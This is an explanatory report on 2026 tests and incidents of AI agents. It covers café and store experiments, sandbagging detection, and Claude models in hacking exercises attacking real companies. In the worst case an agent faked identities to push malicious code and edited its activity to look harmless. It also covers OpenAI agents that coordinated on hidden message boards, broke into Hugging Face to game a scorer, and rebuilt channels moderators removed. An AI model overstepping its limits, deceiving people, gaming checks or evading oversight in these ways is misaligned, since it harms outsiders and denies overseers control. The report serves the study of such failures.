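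AI agents have done worse at running real businesses. In April 2026 Andon Labs gave a Gemini agent called Mona $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm, with human staff to prepare and serve the food. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. But about four weeks after opening, it had spent more than $16,000 and sold only $5,700 worth of goods. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late for the café to sell sandwiches.

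Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited memory, since the agent forgot past orders once they no longer fitted into the text the model could take in. An agent called Luna, which manages a shop in San Francisco, had a similar problem. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the attendance policy it had written. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the shop was losing money fast and had no customers when a reporter visited. In an earlier experiment, journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* talked an AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock.

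Newer models still struggle to make money. In a test that began on November 30, 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon start five online businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but had the smallest average loss, $89, mainly because it spent little.

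Three days is a short time to make a new business profitable, and many human founders would also have lost money. The rules also banned cold outreach to potential customers. But the test was easier than real independence in one respect, because every business came with a bank account and a debit card. The agents never faced the kind of identity check that every model failed in RepliBench.

### What a failed test can mean

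A model that passes one of these tests without cheating can do the task under the test's conditions. As in the tests of goal pursuit, a model that fails may still have the ability. This is a problem for tests like RepliBench, whose main use is to support the claim that a model is safe because it can't replicate.

Sometimes a failure is due to the harness or the prompt rather than the model. AISI found that in late 2024 the best harnesses raised success on a set of programming problems by almost 40% compared with the best model in a basic harness. Palisade did not tune its harnesses or prompts for any particular open model. Runs that failed after the copying agent had started usually did so because a transfer timed out or memory filled up, which a better harness might have prevented. The café's surplus gloves may likewise have resulted more from how Mona's harness stored old orders than from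 poor business judgment by Gemini.

A model may also decline to do the task. Open refusals are easy to count, but their rate varies widely. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of the time in the first stage of Palisade's experiments, never in the second, and 78% in the third. Air and colleagues left refusals out of their success rates, which is reasonable for measuring capability. Quiet avoidance is harder to correct for. In RepliBench, some models said they had finished a task without doing anything, and others skipped steps that seemed unethical. GPT-6.2 Astra's caution may have had a similar effect on its businesses, since it refused to accept websites' terms of service.

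The most worrying possibility is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to hide what it can do. Models can do this when told to. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for signs that they also do it unprompted, and found no case in which a model's chain of thought mentioned an intention to underperform. METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning and judged strategic underperformance unlikely (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). The same review found many cases of cheating, which can make a model look more capable than it is.

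These checks rely largely on what models write, and a model could underperform without writing about it. AISI has also tried detecting sandbagging from a model's activations. This worked well in small models, even on difficult tasks, but both the text-based and activation-based methods became less accurate when AISI tested a larger model on a complex task with tools. Models make more unintentional mistakes on hard tasks, and these can be difficult for monitors to distinguish from deliberate ones. Replication is a hard task of this kind, so a low score on it is especially difficult to interpret.

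## Incidents in which single agents went beyond their task

In tests of replication or business skill, researchers tell the agent what to attempt. But in the summer of 2026, Anthropic and AISI each reported that agents doing cybersecurity exercises had attacked real companies and people that no one had told them to attack. No one had designed these situations to provoke misconduct, so they are better evidence of real behaviour than staged scenarios like the blackmail test. However, there are only a few such incidents, and in most of them several things went wrong at once, so investigators had to recreate the incidents and change one thing at a time to find out what caused the agents' behaviour.

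The exercises were "capture the flag" challenges. An agent receives a fictional scenario and must break into a target computer to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Evaluators use these exercises to measure hacking skill, so they usually switch off the safeguards that stop released models from hacking.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems without permission. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them in July. After discovering a fourth in August, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of tests unrelated to security. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found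 the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

One outside company, which Forkast names as Irregular, built all the exercises. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. The prompts didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. In each run, a single copy of a model worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

Anthropic considers the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 the most serious. The model's task was to hack a fictional company, and it decided to do so by publishing malicious software on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It needed a PyPI account, so it took hundreds of actions looking for an email address, a phone number and money to pay for one. It eventually got the account and published the software, which 15 outside computers installed. These probably all belonged to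 security companies that routinely examine new packages. One of these companies leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the software within an hour.

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target machine when it shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet, spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It then decided that some nearby computers were other contestants' targets, tried to enter several, and got into one. It stopped the attack when it recognised the name of a real company.

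Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its assigned target, a fictional company, then came across a real company with almost the same name. It attacked the real company in four runs. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

In the fourth incident, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the exercise, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times during the run. It also broke into an outside party's machine and read one person's private information.

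### Rerunning a model with different evidence

In July, Anthropic said that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Anthropic later withdrew this explanation because it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs. To test whether those beliefs mattered, it used a method called resampling. Researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, change something the model has just read or written, and let the model continue many times. In longer reruns, another Claude model makes up the results of the tested model's commands, so nothing reaches the real internet. If a change in the evidence makes the harmful action rarer, the evidence was probably affecting the decision.

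| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Added signs that the internet was real | Said the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time either way |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded the software by its original route, though it looked for a simulated route in 22% of reruns |
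| Internal research model, at the point where it originally stopped | None | Backed away in 5.5% of reruns |
| Internal research model, same point | Started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real | Backed away in 100% |
| Internal research model, same point | Started its reasoning with a statement that the internet was simulated | Backed away in 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company had existed for years | Accessed the company's systems in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
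| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Accessed them in 23%, nearly always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the operator prohibiting access | Accessed them in 0% |

Each model's behaviour depended on a different belief. Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence of this did not change its behaviour. It had assumed that it was allowed to attack the company, and it mostly stopped when the researchers contradicted that assumption. The internal model's behaviour depended heavily on whether it described the situation as real in its reasoning. But it usually continued even after seeing a real company's name, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck.

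Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. It changed course when a message removed all doubt that the situation was real, so it may have been treating any doubt as permission to continue. Its statements about a simulation may instead have had no influence on what it did, but that explains the change less well. If the first explanation is right, its belief did affect its behaviour, but only certainty was enough to stop it. That would still be reckless, as it would be for a driver to keep going because the shape in the road is only probably a person.

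The agent's own recent activity also affected whether it stopped. Anthropic added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since reading it. Without the reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the internal model and Opus 4.7. Resampling is limited because each rerun inherits the earlier part of the transcript, so a model may continue a harmful course it would rarely have started.

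### Biased reasoning and recklessness

Anthropic concludes that the incidents involved two failings, biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is already doing. Recklessness means continuing a task even when this could cause harm.

To measure the bias, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly described a result that way in only about 1% of its actions. It treated the results as part of the simulation in 72% and ignored the question in the rest. Some of this gap is reasonable, since the original agent had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access and the copies had not. But Mythos 5 also explained away evidence that should have outweighed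 the prompt. For example, when security companies' scanners installed its software, it took them for scripted actors in the simulation.

The model's answers to questions are harder to excuse. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to its plan, it said they might in as many as 88% of answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the software. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some risk and they asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

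Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5 privately doubted what it wrote. The model's reasoning referred to a simulation in 234 actions. For 44 of these, a tool that translates activations into ordinary language produced text describing the environment as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool sometimes produces false statements. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

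The other models showed the same failings to different degrees. The internal model called 31% of the evidence it gathered about the internet a sign of reality, while separate copies called 66% of it that. When the researchers pointed out the bias, the model always agreed at least in part. Opus 4.7 seldom considered whether it had permission. It initially said it did in 75% of answers, but when the researchers asked who had given permission, it always admitted that its actions weren't allowed.

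An agent's false belief can also mislead the people or programs checking it. An Anthropic monitoring system that uses a Claude model to review transcripts flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it treated the claim that everything was simulated as true. When the researchers removed the chain of thought from the transcripts, it flagged about half. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts also relied on Claude's judgement, so similar reasoning could have hidden other incidents, although the search found this one again.

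### The AI Security Institute's incident

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond what the testers had approved. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's follow-up, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), reports that Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs.

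In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also sent real people messages and files intended to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. One agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

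AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. The institute found no harm, but it noted that in several cases the outcome had depended on one person's vigilance. The incident also involved attempts to hide evidence and to coordinate with other agents, which Anthropic had not found in its four incidents.

AISI gives several causes. The first is the agent's persistence. It kept looking for ways to solve a difficult challenge, and some of those it found involved deceiving people, although no one had told it to. The second is that the task was very hard. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going out of bounds. But it also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly, so an impossible task can't be the whole explanation.

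The other causes were decisions by the testers. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it had no system for monitoring the runs in real time. It also hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people) or to limit how they used the internet. Such instructions had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well.

The attacks were not inevitable under these conditions. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, while the five other models did so in none of their 44 combined runs. Some of those five may have lacked the skill to do it, so the difference isn't necessarily one of character.

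### Who supplied the goal, the skill and the access

In all of these incidents, the evaluators told the agents to find the flag. The models had learned the necessary skills in training by their developers, and the evaluators ran them without the safeguards that normally limit the use of those skills. People gave the agents some of their access, and the agents gained the rest themselves.

| Incident | Access that people supplied | Access the agent gained | Decisions the agent made |
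|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and PyPI | An internet connection, by mistake | An email address, a PyPI account and a security company's login details | To publish malicious software and enter the company's database |
| Internal research model | An internet connection, by mistake | Entry to one outside system | To treat nearby computers as targets, and later to stop |
| Opus 4.7 | An internet connection, by mistake | Entry to a real company's application | To assume it had permission, take users' data and delete an account |
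| Early Opus 4.6 | An internet connection, by mistake | Administrator access to an outside machine | To try to quit, and to attack an outside party when it couldn't |
| Mythos 5 at AISI | An internet connection, on purpose | Accounts under false identities | To submit malicious code, deceive its maintainer and disguise what it had done |

Operators therefore do not fully control what their agents can access. They gave these agents a connection, and the agents used it to get accounts, login details and entry to other people's systems. Mythos 5's search for money and a phone number is a small example of instrumental convergence, since it sought them only to open an account, and sought the account only to find the flag.

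Anthropic found no evidence in its four incidents of any goal beyond the assigned task. Reading transcripts can't rule out a hidden goal, but the behavior of two of the models is evidence against one. The early Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, which would make no sense if it valued its freedom on the internet. Anthropic also reran the internal model from about the point where it lost its target, this time with a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, and the model used the command within four turns every time.

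AISI likewise attributes its agents' behaviour to the task. The final goal was assigned, but the agents chose instrumental goals, such as deceiving a maintainer, that their operators would never have endorsed. This meets only part of the definition of independence, because the agents still depended on their operators to keep running. The Mythos 5 run that attacked PyPI ended when its session timed out, and the Opus 4.6 run ended when it used up its allowance of text.

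### Attacking while calling the attack harmful

In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) announced the results of a longer inquiry. The technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), uses a variant of resampling. The researchers produced a summary of the run up to just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, like the summaries a harness makes of long runs. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with simulated tools, or asked it about the situation.

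With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued or prepared an attack in each of 25 runs. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three runs in 25.

This appears to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one clear statement stopped Mythos 5 from uploading its software. The position of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the last result the model had read, while AISI put its additions in a long summary of earlier work. Anthropic's reminders also became much less effective within a few turns. In both investigations, an explicit prohibition was much more effective than evidence from which the model had to infer one.

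Five other models (Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The result depends partly on the question, however. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, a clear gap between answers and actions remained in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

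A model with such a gap may not believe an attack is harmful at the moment it attacks. The question directs the model's attention to harm, which models often didn't consider on their own. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Some of the gap may therefore reflect inattention rather than overriding a belief, though inattention is no less dangerous to the maintainer.

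When Mythos 5 did discuss whether the maintainer was real, its reasoning was often poor. It treated the project's file of instructions for Claude as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes reasoned that a proper exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This assumes that the attack was required. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

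Random mistakes would have pointed in both directions. Mythos 5 also made these arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favours models whose conclusions let them finish their tasks, whether or not the evidence supports those conclusions. They had no access to the training data, so they couldn't test this.

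### How often models repeat the behaviour

Anthropic and AISI each built simulated exercises to see how common such behaviour is. In Anthropic's exercise, the model could find the flag only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. AISI used 100 scenarios and counted runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

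| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not reported | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not reported | 0% |

Mythos 5 had a far higher percentage than the other Claude models in both sets of results, but the results for the newer models differed widely. Anthropic's definition was broader, and an AI system running its simulation tried to draw out misconduct. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing models within one test, but not for estimating how often a model would attack someone in ordinary use.

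The behaviour also occurs outside hacking exercises. Anthropic gave models programming and data tasks that they couldn't complete without crossing the boundary of their test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, but Mythos 5.1 never did.

In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, every model that caused severe harm had first described the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people or organisations it met were bots or actors. These conclusions were correct because the exercise was a simulation, so the results are harder to apply to the real world.

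XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because their training has improved or because they more often recognise when they are being tested.

Anthropic has some direct evidence for the first. Its alignment training includes tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where a model earns a reward only by accepting failure. The company trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these tasks and one without them. It released the version trained without them, which employees found much more usable, and now considers that decision a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it on a wider range of alignment tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, this copy averaged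 about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1.

AISI's evidence for the second explanation is that Mythos 5 considered whether it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues are therefore not confident that better alignment caused the improvement. Anthropic's training experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because it also measured behaviour in simulations, where the extra training might have made the model better at recognising tests. Both explanations could be partly right.

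A low rate can also reflect a lack of opportunity. When GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 held back in AISI's scenarios, they mostly wrote in their reasoning that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that it would refrain if an attack were easier. Delivery rates were higher for OpenAI's more capable models, at 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. However, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its command results were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet.

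## The Hugging Face incident: many agents acting together

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the agents in the incidents above, which mostly worked alone, these agents belonged to a group of about 1,200 that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had meant to isolate every agent from the others.

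METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of what the agents did. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, wrote it after working at OpenAI's offices for six days. It came out in August, on the same day as OpenAI's own technical report.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program and a specific weakness in it, and must use that weakness to retrieve a flag. Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with some of its usual safeguards off. The agents were not meant to have internet access. Some had budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of those that joined the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest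 ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### From solving the task to fooling the scorer

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible because the specified weakness offers no way to reach the flag. OpenAI reports that 198 of the tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Most of the agents that sought help therefore had no legitimate way to succeed. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the discussion.

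The main message board began on the evening of July 8. One agent had worked out that its task was impossible and noticed that other agents were using the same internal service for downloading software. It left a request for ideas on that service. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Within hours the group had worked out how the test generated its flags, so every agent could get the answer to its own task. An agent that only wanted the right answer could have submitted it and stopped. But the agents had read the research paper describing ExploitGym, and they concluded that an automated scorer would also read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. Nothing the agents did afterwards raised their scores, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out.

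The agents spent the next two days looking for a general way to satisfy the scorer they imagined. Many also looked for ways to hide how they had got their flags, nearly always from the scorer rather than from people. They thought Hugging Face might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could reveal how the scorer worked. On July 10 one agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. Early the next morning, the same agent found a flaw that made the company's servers disclose private data, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. The share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. By July 13 they had run their own commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

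An assigned task had thus led to an attack on an unrelated company. Each step makes sense as a means to the one before, so the final goal of passing the test may never have changed. Instrumental goals normally work this way, and this explains most of what the agents did. But some agents stopped considering whether their work would help with their own task. One wrote that the job had been an exploit challenge but "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

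### Why they joined

METR used AI agents to read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and label their motives. An agent could have several motives.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other runs | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
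| To see what they could find | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned them the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents or the group | 21 |

The investigators did not check these labels carefully. The analysis also identified each agent's main motive. For about 60% it was understanding the scorer, and for about 30% it was finding solutions or other agents' records. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and later became one of the main coordinators, hoped only that old records might contain something new.

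The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra," one wrote. Another explained why it was going ahead anyway, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the transcripts that METR checked for this, no agent decided that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, usually persuaded itself that its targets were simulated.

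Ethical concerns occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering. That objection, made while the group was breaking into a company, shows that the agents could apply a rule against harming outsiders and still fail to apply it to the attack itself.

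None of them told a person. METR searched all its transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. One reasoned that it wasn't its task to report exposed credentials, and others saw no one to report to and didn't look for a way to report. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, as if the group were the proper authority.

OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar cheating more likely. OpenAI also trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool, and believes they generalised from this to unofficial channels. Serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to the internal model.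 Some agents may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions, but METR did not have the scope to investigate this.

### Why some risked their own task

An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so no agent could see how the scorer treated its own submission. The group needed volunteers to submit early and leave behind something that would report to the others, or to try experiments that might ruin their runs. Coordinators looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressured them. One agent promised to take part and then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent told it that the result would "save hundreds" and asked it to keep its word, and the first agent apparently decided to go ahead.

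Several volunteers called their actions altruistic because they would never see the results. Others weighed what they stood to lose. One agent with a very large budget left worried that it was throwing away its chance of passing, but other agents urged it on and it agreed: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

The false belief about scoring made agents think they had little to lose from such sacrifices. Agents called themselves "poisoned" once they had seen the flag that the group had worked out, because they expected the scorer to notice this in their records and fail them. But a poisoned agent could have submitted that flag and passed. Many of the volunteers were therefore risking a pass they could already have had, and they might have refused if they had known. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment still thought it had a good chance of passing.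 It cancelled its own trial minutes before submitting because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

Not all of the cooperation depended on this mistake. Agents freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and METR saw no sign of agents trying to benefit from the group's work without contributing. Agents rarely made explicit deals to exchange help. Helping other agents may therefore have been a goal OpenAI had not assigned, though it could also have been a habit from training in teamwork.

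### What the group could do that one agent could not

A large group gets many chances at a rare discovery. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 0.1% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one would find it is

1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>1200</sup> ≈ 70%

A single agent found the Hugging Face credentials, and hundreds could use them only because the agents had a message board.

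The group could also run experiments that a lone agent could not. On July 11 a volunteer agent, with technical help from about half a dozen others, submitted its answer and left behind a program that reported part of the command used to start the scorer. A lone agent would have stopped running before it could learn anything from the report.

Work could also continue after the agents doing it stopped. When the founder of the message board was running low on budget, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself. The founder sent it a file of notes, and it went on to organise hundreds of other agents. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to the new agent.

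The agents developed rules for working together as they went. They named owners for shared resources, announced holds on risky actions, and gave others a chance to veto plans. In one case, a file disappeared and its owner did not respond. A teammate with a copy looked up how the group had handled an earlier delay, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. By the end of July 13, at least 19 had published the keys needed to check their signatures.

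These rules often failed. One agent proposed a risky action, waited about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Others overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to pause. Several confidently predicted when their computers would next reset, and were wrong. Above all, the group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

METR believes that even a very long-running single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones, but it isn't sure how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Nobody has tested the same agents with the same tasks and budgets but no message board. The experiments on submitted answers are the clearest case of a group ability because they don't depend on such a comparison. Most capability tests, including time horizons, measure one agent at a time, so a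 company that runs thousands of copies of a model may have a more capable system than its tests suggest.

### What the group still depended on

The group broke into machines outside OpenAI and used them to store files, run commands and reach the internet. But the agents' models ran on OpenAI's computers, within budgets that OpenAI had set. At about 1:30 a.m. on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once. By early that morning, all 11 agents that METR's analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. The attack dwindled, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. Some of them found that their credentials no longer worked and decided to wait.

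These agents therefore had little control over their own survival, and the group lost its power when its members' runs ended. The tendency to form such groups lasted longer. OpenAI had rebuilt the affected service on July 6 after an outage, which erased an earlier message board, and agents had created new ones within about a day of the tests restarting. The model had already learned to look for a message board, so the agents didn't need the old one.

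The group also benefited from OpenAI's inattention. An alert on June 27 led staff to an earlier message board, but they decided the test could continue. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until July 20, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator access to a research cluster. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access to one service. OpenAI then stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created, and by July 25 had stopped running the internal model altogether. The agents lasted so long because nobody was trying to stop them, so the incident is weak evidence about whether they could have resisted a shutdown.

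### Limits of the investigation

OpenAI decided which period METR could study, June 26 to July 13, and could remove confidential information from the report. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR says that, apart from exceptions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

METR's first set of transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, but OpenAI later supplied about 1,300 transcripts covering a little over 90% of the activity on the board. To check this coverage, METR picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 of them to the exact actions that wrote them.

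The analysis is less reliable than the data. Most transcripts were far too long for people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. In one case it didn't make clear that an agent's misleading description of its own code was deceptive. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but isn't confident that its investigators would have noticed a lie. Some findings also rest on small samples. For example, METR checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents were aware they were out of scope.

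METR also couldn't use resampling to test which beliefs mattered, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, because OpenAI had blocked access to the internal model. The claim that a false belief about the scorer drove the attack therefore relies on what the agents wrote, but their behaviour strongly supports it. They kept working for days after they had the flags, which makes little sense unless they thought the flags weren't enough.

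### A German wiki and government websites

OpenAI's agents had already been writing to each other on the public internet. Reuters reported in September that researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), people had edited the site about 20 times in the previous decade, and OpenAI admitted it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

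According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, the first posts appeared on May 24, and about 13,000 of the edits were made in a single week in June. When a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, the agents noticed and made backup copies with names at the end of the alphabet. OpenAI told Reuters that the wiki had nothing to do with the Hugging Face attack. The two may be separate events, but the agents behaved in much the same way in both. Restoring a channel that someone is trying to remove is a simple example of steering toward an outcome.

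The government cases look milder. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that OpenAI's agents read public information from the Census Bureau and two Securities and Exchange Commission sites. OpenAI found no use of the commission's passwords and no access to private data there. The research group Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also attempted a crude hack of a Department of Education website. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its systems. Transluce also found unexpected activity on other federal and state sites, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

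### The dispute over "rogue"

News reports often called these agents "rogue". Higgins's *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (2026) objects that the word implies the agents independently decided to do something forbidden. Higgins argues that OpenAI's agents did unexpected things that nobody had restricted, and that calling them rogue lets the company avoid responsibility. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) also says the word unhelpfully treats software as a person, though it takes the incidents seriously.

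Higgins was writing mainly about the government websites, and the claim fits some of those cases, such as an agent doing the ordinary work of reading public census figures to answer a question. The claim does not fit the Hugging Face attack. ExploitGym's instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness, and the agents deliberately got around technical barriers that OpenAI had set up. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI left the exact prompt out of its report, so outsiders have to rely on METR's description of it. But the agents' remarks about what the user had authorised show that they understood there was a limit. The claim also fails for much of the activity on wikis. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* summarises a Reuters report on more than ten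 other sites, which agents used during a test that restricted them from posting on the web.

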